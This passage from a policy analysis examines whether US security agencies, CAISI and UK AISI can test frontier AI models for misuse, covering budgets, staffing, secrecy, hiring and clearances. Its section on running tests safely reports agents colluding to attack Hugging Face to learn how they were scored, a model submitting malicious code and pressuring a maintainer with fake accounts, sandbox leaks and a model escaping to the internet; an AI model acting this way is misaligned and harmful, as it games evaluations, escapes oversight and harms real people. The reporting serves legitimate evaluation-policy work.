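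The agencies can also call on contractors, including federally funded research and development centres, which are independent organisations that do long-term work for government sponsors. These centres include MITRE, RAND and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and many of their staff already have security clearances. In *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), the policy research organisation LawAI describes them as probably the government's most accessible source of outside help in the near term, but judges that they could not meet the need on their own.

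### Reasons to think they are short of it

LawAI's report is the fullest public attempt to find out where America's AI security specialists work. Its researchers interviewed current and former officials, consulted outside experts and searched public records. They found pockets of expertise in CAISI, DARPA, the national laboratories and elsewhere, but described the teams as typically small and overextended. Most of the specialists worked outside the government. The frontier AI companies employed hundreds of safety and security researchers, whereas CAISI had just over 20 staff in total, whose work covered several subjects besides evaluation.

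One interviewee called CAISI the government's leading group on AI assessments. If that was right in 2025, no security agency had a better group, despite the October 2024 orders. But the interviewee may not have known what the NSA was doing. LawAI could not estimate the NSA's talent, and it found that agencies often do not clearly understand one another's technical abilities.

The finding most relevant to misuse assessment is that, according to interviewees, very few people were world-class experts in both AI and a field such as biology or cybersecurity. The government had many good cyber specialists, but relatively few of them also understood AI well, and one interviewee described an acute shortage of people who could manage projects combining the two. In biology, an interviewee said specialists were leaving the government, although NIST and the Energy Department's laboratories still had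 some.

These interviews indicate that in 2025 not many good hackers had picked up the necessary machine learning on the job, though many might be able to. This weakens the case for assuming that they will. More may have done so since April 2026, when Mythos appeared and gave every cyber agency a strong reason to learn.

One interview participant thought the shortage was less severe at the national laboratories, which they said had more expertise than people generally realise but also had trouble recruiting. This supports the idea that weapons laboratories are further ahead than their few publications suggest, but it is one person's opinion.

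LawAI asked whether the government could respond to an AI emergency, such as a hidden fault in a system that protects the power grid, which is a somewhat different question from whether agencies can assess misuse. Responding to an emergency takes many more people, in more specialities, than testing one model does. A team of 15 could be large enough to run a good cyber evaluation even if it were far too small for a national crisis. LawAI was also arguing for a reserve of outside experts, which is easier to justify if the shortage is severe.

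Official reviews of the defence AI workforce support the same conclusion but are less specific. In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert panel set up by Congress, warned of an alarming talent deficit in the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Defense Department had serious trouble identifying its own AI workforce. The department will struggle to assemble a testing team if it doesn't know who its AI specialists are.

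The same confusion could also hide skilled staff. In a 2021 study, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that the department had people with relevant skills but found it hard to identify and use them. None of these reviews counted people who can elicit a frontier model's capabilities or fine-tune one. Most of the people they studied buy, build or run AI for military purposes, and two of the three reviews came out before ChatGPT. The reviews are good evidence that the Pentagon manages technical talent badly, but they reveal little about its ability to test models for misuse in 2026.

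Some people in industry share the doubts. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, Rajeev Gupta, a co-founder of the insurance company Cowbell, said it was unclear which agency had the expertise and staff to evaluate models fast enough to keep up with progress. He spoke as an outsider, with no more access to classified work than other critics.

The evidence suggests that the NSA can probably elicit AI models' cyber abilities competently and that the weapons laboratories have at least begun to do the same for nuclear risks. There is little evidence that either has as many people experienced in training frontier models as a leading AI company does. Forecasting is the hardest skill to judge because hardly any public record of it exists outside Britain.

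### Objections to the NSA's role

The most direct objection on grounds of expertise comes from *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation. The federation argues that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside the process has the technical knowledge and authority to catch a mistake. For example, if the NSA used too small a token budget both to set the threshold and to test new models, the results would look consistent but miss much of what an attacker could do.

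The executive order partly addresses this concern by requiring three agencies to develop the benchmark together and the director to consult the national cyber director, the White House science adviser, CISA and others. But consultation catches technical errors only if the people consulted can recognise them. CISA is short of staff, and most of the others are small policy offices. NIST, whose testing centre has published its methods for other models, helps shape the benchmark, but the director does not have to consult it about the threshold.

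The federation wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors, while the security agencies keep the final decision. Its candidates include MITRE, Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. This would take time and money, but the federation considers it manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. The centres are funded largely by the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, and not by AI developers, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the agency whose work they were checking.

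Developers have a related complaint. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, objected that a company cannot refuse the label even if it declines to take part in the programme. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes him as saying that the benchmark is one "you can't see or contest". His concern was fairness to companies, but access to the test also matters for accuracy. OpenAI's staff knew how their model was supposed to work, so they were able to discover that a test was discarding its reasoning, which they could not have done if they had not been allowed to see the test.

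The order lets the agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the NSA could ask a company to check the NSA's test setup. But it would have good reasons to keep the tasks secret. Published tasks could end up in a model's training data and inflate its score, and tasks built on real attack methods would be useful to hackers. The NSA could avoid most of these risks by showing a company's cleared staff the scaffold, the settings and a few sample transcripts, but not the full test.

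SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants CAISI, a civilian scientific body, to evaluate frontier models instead of the NSA. CAISI had an advantage in experience. The Congressional Research Service explains that NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. OpenAI was therefore recommending an evaluator it had already worked with, which may have influenced its choice.

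The best argument for involving the NSA is that, unlike CAISI, it carries out cyberattacks. Its operators know which steps of a real operation are hard, and they can include secret methods in a test. Much of the disagreement is about whether an intelligence agency should have so much influence over commercial products, and better machine learning skills at the NSA would not settle that question. The two bodies have complementary expertise, and the 2024 plan used both. Horizon noted that the Commerce Department became more central again within weeks of the June order.

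### What secrecy hides

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the voluntary testing framework. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not release the document, the testing metrics or a starting date. The framework was still secret in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

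Outsiders therefore don't know how many people at the NSA test frontier models, or how many of them have trained one. They don't know whether the agency receives reduced-safeguard models, how large its token budgets are, how many attempts it allows, or where the threshold lies. They also don't know whether the weapons laboratories ever completed the tests of fine-tuned models that Biden ordered, or whether the classified annex to NSPM-11 has revived them.

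This silence does not show whether the agencies have the skill. The NSA would be just as quiet whether it had the best cyber evaluation team in the world or ran each task five times through a plain interface and trusted the result. A fault like the one OpenAI found in ARC-AGI-3 could last for years in a classified test unless someone inside noticed it.

The secrecy may also have spread to the civilian side. In June, *CAISI Letter* (2026), from Senator Budd's office, cited reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* describes this as censorship. CAISI published assessments of Chinese models in July and September, so any ban was only partial. If it covered American models, outsiders would lose one of the few sets of government results they could compare with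 the NSA's claims.

The government could reveal more without helping attackers. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the benchmark classified while publishing a simpler threshold, based on computing power or capability, that would tell developers whether to expect a review. This would make the scheme more predictable but would not show whether the testers are competent. To show that, the NSA could run a well-known open-weight model on a public hacking benchmark and publish its score, token budget and number of attempts. CAISI did a similar check when it reproduced some of Z.ai's published results for GLM-5.2. If the NSA scored well below what other laboratories get from the same model, that would be a clear reason to doubt its secret tests too.

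## Machine learning capacity in civilian institutes and AI companies

People who doubt that security agencies can test frontier models usually assume that AI companies and civilian institutes have the expertise the agencies lack. The evidence mostly supports this assumption, which outsiders can check more easily than the NSA's abilities because companies and institutes publish much more of their work. But the American institute is far smaller and less stable than the British one, and in July 2026 a leading company and the British institute each lost control of a test.

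### How much money the institutes have

Press reports differ on the funding of the American centre, now called CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts the centre's funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July, puts it at about $15 million and UK AISI's at almost six times that.

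Transformer and the Associated Press give different figures for the American centre's budget mostly because of a loan. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, and the centre also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026. Transformer counted half the loan, for a total of $15 million, and the Associated Press left it out. The two reports imply similar British budgets, since the Associated Press's eight times $10 million is $80 million and Transformer's almost six times $15 million is a little under $90 million. The $10 million figure is probably the better one now, because the period that IFP gives for the loan ended with the fiscal year on 30 September.

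Several other sums have come up in the debate over what the centre should get.

| Amount per year | What it is |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's appropriation for fiscal year 2026 |
| $15 million | The appropriation plus half of the loan |
| $20 million | Funding in a bill before the House of Representatives |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a limited version of the centre |
| $27 million | The president's budget request for fiscal year 2027 |
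| $80–90 million | UK AISI's budget, worked out from the two press comparisons |
| $84 million | IFP's upper estimate for a centre that could do all its assigned work |
| $100 million | Funding in a draft of a broader AI bill |

The bill would authorise $20 million and write the centre into law, and the House science committee advanced it in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if it passes, Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

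IFP assumes that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave almost nothing for computing. IFP estimates that monitoring AI progress and running evaluations, work that is in large part elicitation, costs $13.7 million, more than the centre's whole appropriation.

The $84 million is an advocate's estimate, and it includes money for work that has little to do with misuse, such as $10.2 million for sharing findings, shaping international standards and coordinating with industry. IFP also used UK AISI's staffing as a guide, which helps explain why the total is close to UK AISI's budget.

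IFP's estimate may allow too little for the computing that misuse assessment needs. It sets computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or less than $6 million a year. The attacker in OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss had a computing budget in the millions, so one or two such tests could use up the centre's allowance for the year.

### Who works there

LawAI's 2025 report counted just over 20 people at CAISI. DSIT, Britain's science and technology ministry, reports that UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, nearly five times as many, even without policy and operations staff. Transformer puts UK AISI's staff at more than three times CAISI's, so CAISI may have grown since 2025, or the counts may cover different kinds of employee.

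Both institutes have hired from AI companies. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Paul Christiano, who was head of AI safety at CAISI, once led OpenAI's work on alignment, the study of how to make models do what people intend. Transformer reports that many people think CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. CAISI seems to have the right kind of people but not enough of them.

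CAISSI's careers page, updated on 30 September, lists six teams. If the centre's total staff is still in the twenties, the teams average about four people each. The cyber team tests whether models can find and exploit software flaws, and the chemical and biological team writes benchmarks and runs evaluations. A third team, Frontier Assessment, studies how models' abilities may change over time, so at least some staff do forecasting. None of the team descriptions mentions fine-tuning a model to find out how dangerous it could become.

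None of the six teams was hiring, and employees must be US citizens, which rules out many machine learning researchers. UK AISI was still recruiting in August. Its advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* describes the institute as the world's largest and best-funded team working on advanced AI risks.

### Access to models and findings

The gap between the institutes is smaller in access to models. Anthropic and OpenAI have had testing agreements with the American centre since 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026 that allow tests before and after a model's release. CAISI (2026) said at the time that developers often gave it models with reduced or no safeguards, and that the agreements supported testing in classified environments.

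According to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the three new agreements later that month without explanation. CAISI's careers page still describes companies as voluntary partners in testing models before release, so the testing seems to have continued.

DSIT reports that UK AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers. For tests of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave UK AISI "helpful-only" versions, which carry out requests that the public versions refuse. When the two institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, they compared it with American models whose outer safeguards, such as filters, were switched off. Some American companies therefore give both governments much better access than the public gets.

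Companies still provide this access voluntarily. UK AISI's collaborations with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere are part of wider agreements between those companies and the British government. This may make it harder for a company to withdraw, but it could also make ministers reluctant to upset a company whose investment they want.

Company system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its tests, are one of the few places where outsiders can see what the institutes found. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered and none from CAISI.

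This counts in UK AISI's favour, but it is a crude measure of skill. A company decides what to put in its card, and CAISI may have reported results that the company or the government wanted to keep private. The vulnerabilities are mostly ways round a model's safeguards, and an institute could be excellent at finding those and still underestimate how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

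In 2025, CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites on a person's behalf. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI's engineers at first thought other safeguards made the flaws useless to an attacker. Researchers then combined the flaws with a known technique for hijacking AI agents. The combined attack worked about half the time and could let an intruder control the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

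CAISI could find the attack because its staff understood both conventional hacking and how text can mislead an AI agent. A machine learning researcher might never have looked for the two flaws, and an ordinary security tester who found them might have dismissed them. UK AISI has similar staff. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes a team that includes specialists in adversarial machine learning, the study of how to make models fail.

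### Three leaders in four months

CAISI lost two directors between April and July 2026. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. Transformer reports that this was partly because the administration dislikes Anthropic. It is less clear whether Burns left CAISI altogether. Mitchell (2026) first reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Burns would leave, then withdrew that statement.

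Chris Fall took over CAISI and resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios that the appointment was always temporary. But Khanna (2026), a letter from a senior House Democrat to the commerce secretary, cites press reports that the White House had forced Fall out as well. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head, and CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

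The White House has also taken closer control of CAISSI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to the science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

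Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress unwelcome findings. Supporters think the move could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. They have a point about influence. In the summer, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable days before the government blocked access to them, but Transformer reports that its results had little effect on the decision. Still, three senior people are a large loss for such a small centre if they stop doing technical work when they move.

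### What the June order stopped

According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June 2026, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the reports as covering the capabilities of leading models.

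NIST's list of the centre's publications includes several from after June, so the Associated Press's November report that the centre had stopped publishing its research was too broad. These later publications give a fairly good idea of what did stop.

| Kind of work | What happened after the June order |
|---|---|
| Tests of American models inside the government | Probably continued |
| Separate public reports on American models | None on NIST's list |
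| American results as comparisons in other reports | Still public in July |
| Assessments of Chinese models | Three between July and September |
| Findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship | Reportedly dropped |
| Guidance on test methods and incidents | Continued in October and November |

The order seems to have stopped separate public reports on American models, but CAISI (2026) still released its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July, more than five weeks after the reported order. The Kimi K3 report also includes some information about American models. The most capable ones completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 17 for Kimi K3.

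The order may have prevented future reports more than it ended an established series. NIST's list includes a joint British and American test of an American model from late 2024, but its model evaluations from 2025 and the first half of 2026 are of Chinese models. The pause has also lasted longer than its stated reason suggests. The White House finalised its testing framework in early August, but NIST had not added a separate report on an American model to the list by the time CAISSI published its draft on uplift studies in November.

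Members of both parties have objected. In a June letter, Republican senator Budd (2026) asked the administration to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible and work alongside the NSA. Khanna's August letter focused more on the missing findings on propaganda and censorship, topics the administration had directed CAISI to study in its own AI Action Plan. Because those findings have little to do with weapons, their disappearance suggests that the restrictions went beyond protecting dangerous technical details.

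Britain has no comparable restriction. UK AISI published its evaluation of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview on 13 April 2026, the same month Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations. As a result, the public can learn more about some American models from the British government than from the US government.

### What companies and independent evaluators can do

No government body can study a frontier model as closely as the company that trained it. The company knows what data it used and can test versions saved at different stages of training. It can also read the model's private reasoning, train the model further with the tools used to build it, and search customers' conversations for real attempts at misuse. UK AISI gets some of this access from companies that agree to provide it, but it cannot repeat a company's training run to find out how the model gained an ability.

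Independent evaluators include METR and Epoch AI, which track how fast models are improving, and Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether models deceive the people who oversee them. Such testing helps spot a model that deliberately underperforms. None of these organisations needs the White House's permission to publish a report on an American model, but they usually depend on companies for early access to models and know little of what weapons laboratories keep secret.

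A company that assesses its own model has a conflict of interest. A high score on a misuse test may force it to delay a release or add safeguards that annoy customers, while a low score lets it go ahead. The company can get a low score without falsifying anything, by stopping work on the scaffold a week early or accepting a failed training run as proof that the model cannot learn a task.

OpenAI had good reason to find the ARC-AGI-3 fault, because it wanted a higher score. If the same model had done badly on a test of weapons knowledge, the company would have gained nothing commercially from finding a fault in the test. Its safety staff might have looked just as hard, but outsiders would have had to trust that they had.

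AI companies can occasionally have an incentive to overstate risk rather than understate it, since a frightening result also makes a model look powerful. Companies do publish awkward findings, as OpenAI did about the weaknesses of its gpt-oss tests. A sensible response to the conflict of interest is to have someone without a stake in the release repeat the most important tests. For American models, UK AISI is currently best placed to do that and publish the results.

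### Running a test safely

Good elicitation makes a test more dangerous to run. Testers remove safeguards, add tools, allow thousands of steps and sometimes give the model internet access. These changes make it easier for the model both to do the task and to act outside the test.

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how OpenAI scored the evaluation. OpenAI's staff failed to contain the agents, even though few organisations know more about AI agents than OpenAI does.

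UK AISI had a similar failure the same month, when agents in what it calls a routine cyber evaluation took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that the agents ran on OpenAI and Anthropic models and that the institute changed its evaluation protocols afterwards. The institute's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, describes how Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI says no harm resulted. Anthropic's own review, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, notes that the test ran with internet access and with cyber safeguards turned off.

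Smaller leaks can happen too. In another UK AISI experiment, an open-source agent called OpenClaw ran inside a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from other systems. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, inferred a human operator's identity and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A weapons laboratory would have good reason to worry about such leaks, because a model that learned its testers' names or plans might reveal them later in the test.

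Open-weight models make containment a problem for many more testers, because anyone, including people who have never had to contain a hostile program, can download one and run it with powerful tools. According to Khanna's letter, one such model, Kimi K3, escaped from an outside tester's environment in August and reached the open internet.

Security agencies may have an advantage here, because they have spent decades keeping sensitive networks separate from the internet and watching for intruders, and they could probably teach the institutes a good deal about isolation. But their experience is mostly with people trying to break in, whereas an AI agent starts inside and may try thousands of ways out. The agencies' record is also hard to compare with UK AISI's, because the institute disclosed its own failure, while an agency that lost control of a classified test might never do so.

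Complete isolation can also make a test underestimate the model an attacker could use. The biology gains in OpenAI's worst-case test came partly from web searches, so a laboratory without internet access would have measured a weaker model. Testers can instead give the model a saved copy of useful websites, but this takes more work, and the copy will lack any page they did not think to save.

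## Bringing machine learning experts into security agencies

Most people who know how to test AI systems for misuse risks work for AI companies, civilian institutes and universities. To hire one, a security agency has to find the right person, offer enough money, deal with any shares the person owns in AI companies, grant a security clearance and supply good tools. It then has to keep the person's skills up to date. Most of the public evidence about these steps is American.

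### Finding the right person

Many technical people are at least curious about government work. The US Tech Force, a federal programme that places engineers in agencies for one or two years, drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. That figure comes from *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump.

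LawAI found that hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to recruit and assess AI specialists quickly. Applicants with the title "machine learning engineer" may have spent years fine-tuning language models, or may have worked only on recognising vehicles in photographs. An interviewer could show candidates a transcript of a failed test and ask what went wrong, but would need to know the answer. An agency with no suitable interviewer could borrow one from the Commerce Department's testing centre for its first few interviews.

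Federal hiring rules are a smaller obstacle than they used to be, because the Office of Personnel Management lets agencies skip many of them for technical AI jobs until 2028. Yet the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) found that even the expedited routes it examined routinely take three to six months. LawAI's *US Tech Force* puts ordinary federal hiring at about 100 days, so the special routes may reduce paperwork more than they shorten hiring.

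### Pay

In 2025, the maximum salary was $195,200 on the ordinary federal pay scale and $250,600 on the scale for top officials. According to data cited by the America First Policy Institute, the median software engineer at AI companies earns more than $500,000. The ordinary federal maximum is less than 40% of that, and misuse assessment needs people who are more skilled than the median engineer.

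A cap on total pay limits how much bonuses can help. An agency can add 25% of salary, or 50% with approval from the Office of Personnel Management, but salary, bonuses and awards together may not exceed $250,600. Someone earning $195,200 could therefore receive at most $55,400 more, although a 50% bonus would be $97,600.

The Office of Personnel Management can approve higher pay for a position it considers critical, and the Pentagon can hire a limited number of "Highly Qualified Experts" outside the usual pay range. The America First Policy Institute proposes letting other agencies hire up to 20 AI experts each on similar terms. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* proposes a separate pay system for national-security AI specialists, and notes that Congress has already created one for the Pentagon's cyber staff.

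A misuse testing team can be much smaller than a permanent emergency force. Twenty people at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, which is as much as Congress gave all of CAISI for 2026 but very little next to an intelligence budget of tens of billions. LawAI considers it prohibitively expensive to keep hundreds of AI specialists in government at competitive salaries, which is a fair objection to a large permanent emergency force but not to a team of this size.

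Britain's experience suggests that recruitment doesn't depend only on pay. UK AISI's job advertisements in 2025 offered up to £145,000 (roughly $190,000), much of it as an allowance for technical skills on top of a civil-service salary. That is about the ordinary maximum for US government pay, yet the institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff. AI companies generally pay less in London than in San Francisco, so the same salary is more competitive there. UK AISI's researchers can also publish their work under their own names, which recruits to GCHQ or the NSA usually cannot do.

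### Company shares

Many AI experts hold stock options, unvested shares or other claims on a company's profits. Conflict-of-interest rules stop federal employees from taking official action that could unduly benefit them financially. An engineer who modernises a benefits website may have little trouble keeping shares in an AI company, but a misuse assessor has to judge that company's models and its competitors'. A worrying result could delay a release and lower the value of the assessor's shares, or raise it if the model belongs to a competitor.

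Selling the shares removes the conflict of interest, but few people want to do that for a job that lasts a year or two. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) adds that restrictions on what people may do after leaving government could interfere with their later careers. Tech Force expects its recruits to keep their deferred pay, subject to a review by their companies. LawAI warns that agency ethics offices may also need to review each case, and that their conclusions could change when someone moves to a new project.

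This uncertainty probably matters most to senior people, who have the most money at stake. They are also the most likely to have run a large training project, which is the experience agencies seem to lack most. As a partial solution, they could build scaffolds and training tools while colleagues without shares test the models and write the verdicts.

### Clearances

A Secret clearance typically takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented information, which is restricted to people approved for a particular programme, can take six months to over a year. Only US citizens can obtain these clearances, which excludes a significant share of the AI experts working in America. LawAI also found that the rules on past drug use may disqualify or discourage others, especially in places like Silicon Valley.

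Hiring and vetting can overlap, in which case the total time depends on how long the clearance takes. If one follows the other, the two could take nine to 18 months, or longer. At the current rate, the time horizons of AI models on software tasks grow about threefold in six months, tenfold in 12 and 32-fold in 18. Most candidates would presumably keep their old jobs while they waited, so their skills would not suffer, but the agency would have to assess several generations of models without them.

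Agencies can grant clearances faster when they want to. The Institute for Law & AI points out that some political appointees have received theirs within weeks or days. Interim clearances, which let people start before the final decision, can save months, but agencies use them unevenly. The institute also recommends that agencies accept one another's clearances and review a shorter period of applicants' past drug use.

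A clearance agency official said advanced AI can cut parts of the vetting process from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). The total delay will fall less if other parts still need an investigator.

Some of the work does not require a clearance. A new recruit could fine-tune a public model such as GLM-5.2, build scaffolds and run unclassified hacking tests from the first week. The agency would need an unclassified laboratory and a manager willing to let an uncleared employee do useful work there.

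### How skill fades inside an agency

Once cleared, a specialist may work with older models than the public uses. In NSPM-11, the White House told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to change their procurement by early October 2026 to close the "capability gap" between the models available to the public and those available to national-security staff. Before a new model can run on a classified network, an agency has to agree on a contract, confirm that the software is secure and find enough computing power. The America First Policy Institute blames a shortage of secure computing for some of the delays.

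On the current trend, a model that reaches an agency six months late has about a third of the time horizon of the best model outside the agency. Testers may also learn habits from it that are wrong for its successors. For example, if an older model gained little from a large token budget, a tester who spent a year with it could reasonably conclude that a small budget was enough, and then underestimate the next model.

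People at AI companies learn much of what they know from colleagues. Someone who wonders why a model keeps losing track of a task can ask the person who trained it. An agency employee may not be allowed to describe the problem to anyone outside, and the solution may not appear in any published paper. One reason LawAI gives for relying on outsiders in a crisis is that AI changes so fast that people at the frontier usually have the most current expertise.

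Some machine learning skills stay useful longer than others. A good tester will still know in five years how to design a fair comparison and why a series of failures can be misleading. Knowing a model's memory settings or which training method works on it may be useless within months. Experience with large training runs is especially hard to maintain at an agency that seldom does them.

The NSA's testers may be better placed than most of their colleagues to keep up with new models, because the voluntary scheme's 30-day testing period lets them work with those models before almost anyone else outside the developer. Staff on a closed network who use only the models installed there are at greater risk of falling behind. Regular time in an unclassified laboratory, with ordinary commercial accounts, would reduce that risk cheaply.

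### What Tech Force has delivered

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched Tech Force, the largest American effort to recruit technologists, in December 2025, with a goal of 1,000 people in the first group. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that only ten had started work by early June 2026. Finding willing recruits was not the main problem, since OPM had hired about 200 people by May and most of them were still waiting to begin.

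The number at work rose to about 60 later in June and about 500 by 17 November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). That is half the original goal but twice as many as the previous administration's AI Talent Surge hired in about a year. The Energy Department's chief information officer complained in June that it takes a long time to get new recruits started. An official at another agency said the legal preference for veterans had made hiring difficult.

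Very few of Tech Force's 500 recruits may be able to assess a frontier model. The programme mostly seeks people early in their careers, and its advertised projects include using AI, building applications and modernising data systems. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the list does not include evaluating AI models, though it thinks such work would fit the programme and attract good applicants. If only 2% of the recruits did such work, they would number ten, about half of CAISI's entire staff in 2025.

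Later additions bring the programme closer to the security agencies. Executive Order 14409 gave OPM until 1 August to expand recruitment of cybersecurity specialists through Tech Force, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2026). War Force, the Pentagon's branch of the programme, aims to recruit hundreds of engineers with skills that include machine learning, according to Jamison's *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative* (2026).

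*Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation* (Tucker, 2026) describes War Force's purpose as putting AI to use. War Force is also looking mainly for young people to serve two-year terms, so a recruit who waits a year after starting for a Top Secret clearance will have only a year left for classified work.

OPM has to manage all this with far fewer staff. Heckman (2026) reports in *OPM shrinks its workforce by a third, seeks further staffing cuts* that the agency's workforce had shrunk by a third by July and that it was seeking further cuts.

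### The strategic reserve

NSPM-11 also ordered OPM to "initiate efforts" within 120 days to set up an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, a group of outside experts whom the government could call on. This is a weak requirement, and the reserve was still at the planning stage two months after the deadline.

On 1 December 2026, OPM published a draft recruitment website by mistake and soon took it down. Wolfram (2026) summarises the Washington Sun's account in *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency*. Volunteers would advise the Defense Department in emergencies, including on where advanced models are reliable and where they fail. They would keep their day jobs, which avoids the pay problem, but they would have to be US citizens with security clearances, two of the biggest limits on who can join.

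A reserve could prevent skills from fading, because its members would continue frontier work between assignments. According to the draft, they would probably be special government employees, who can generally work for the government up to 130 days a year. That would cover the working days in about six 30-day testing periods. An agency could use reservists for routine assessments as well as emergencies.

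Reservists keep their skills fresh by staying in their industry jobs, but this also worsens their conflicts of interest. A reservist from an AI company would draw a salary from it while advising the government. Officials say volunteers would never advise on matters connected to their employers. That rule would exclude the people who know a model best from any assessment of it. It might still let them assess a competitor's model, even though their employer would have a commercial interest in the result. OPM is working on conflict rules with federal ethics officials. Dan Meyer, a lawyer interviewed by the Washington Sun, said of such unpaid roles that "it has been tried, and it has been difficult".

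Americans for Responsible Innovation worries more about whether the reserve will last, since Congress has neither given it dedicated funding nor established it in law. The group wants Congress to establish a reserve whose members already hold clearances. LawAI's version would also give members pay and job protection like those of military reservists, and hold regular joint exercises. The exercises matter for misuse assessment because someone who first sees the agency's computers on day one of a 30-day test will waste much of the time.

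### Borrowing staff from other employers

Agencies have several legal ways to bring in outsiders for a limited time. LawAI and the America First Policy Institute describe the main ones.

| Route | Whom it can bring in | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | People from universities, federal research centres and some non-profits, whose employers can share the cost | Excludes for-profit companies |
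| Expert or consultant appointment | People from any sector, including companies | They may not do work that regular staff already do |
| Schedule A appointment | People from any sector, with a wider range of duties | Their employers cannot share the cost |
| Public-Private Talent Exchange | People from companies, for fixed terms | Pentagon only |

The first route excludes AI companies such as OpenAI and Google, which employ most people with experience training frontier models. It could bring in academics and perhaps staff from non-profit evaluators such as METR, who know a lot about elicitation and forecasting. LawAI suggests that Congress extend it to companies, with safeguards against undue influence. A drawback of the limit on consultants is that the more testing an agency's own staff do, the less a consultant may be allowed to help with.

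Under the Industry 100 scheme, companies lend staff part-time to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, and continue to pay them. The scheme brings in cybersecurity staff, but there is little public evidence that it has brought in many people who train frontier models. It does show that a security agency can work regularly with people who remain on a company's payroll.

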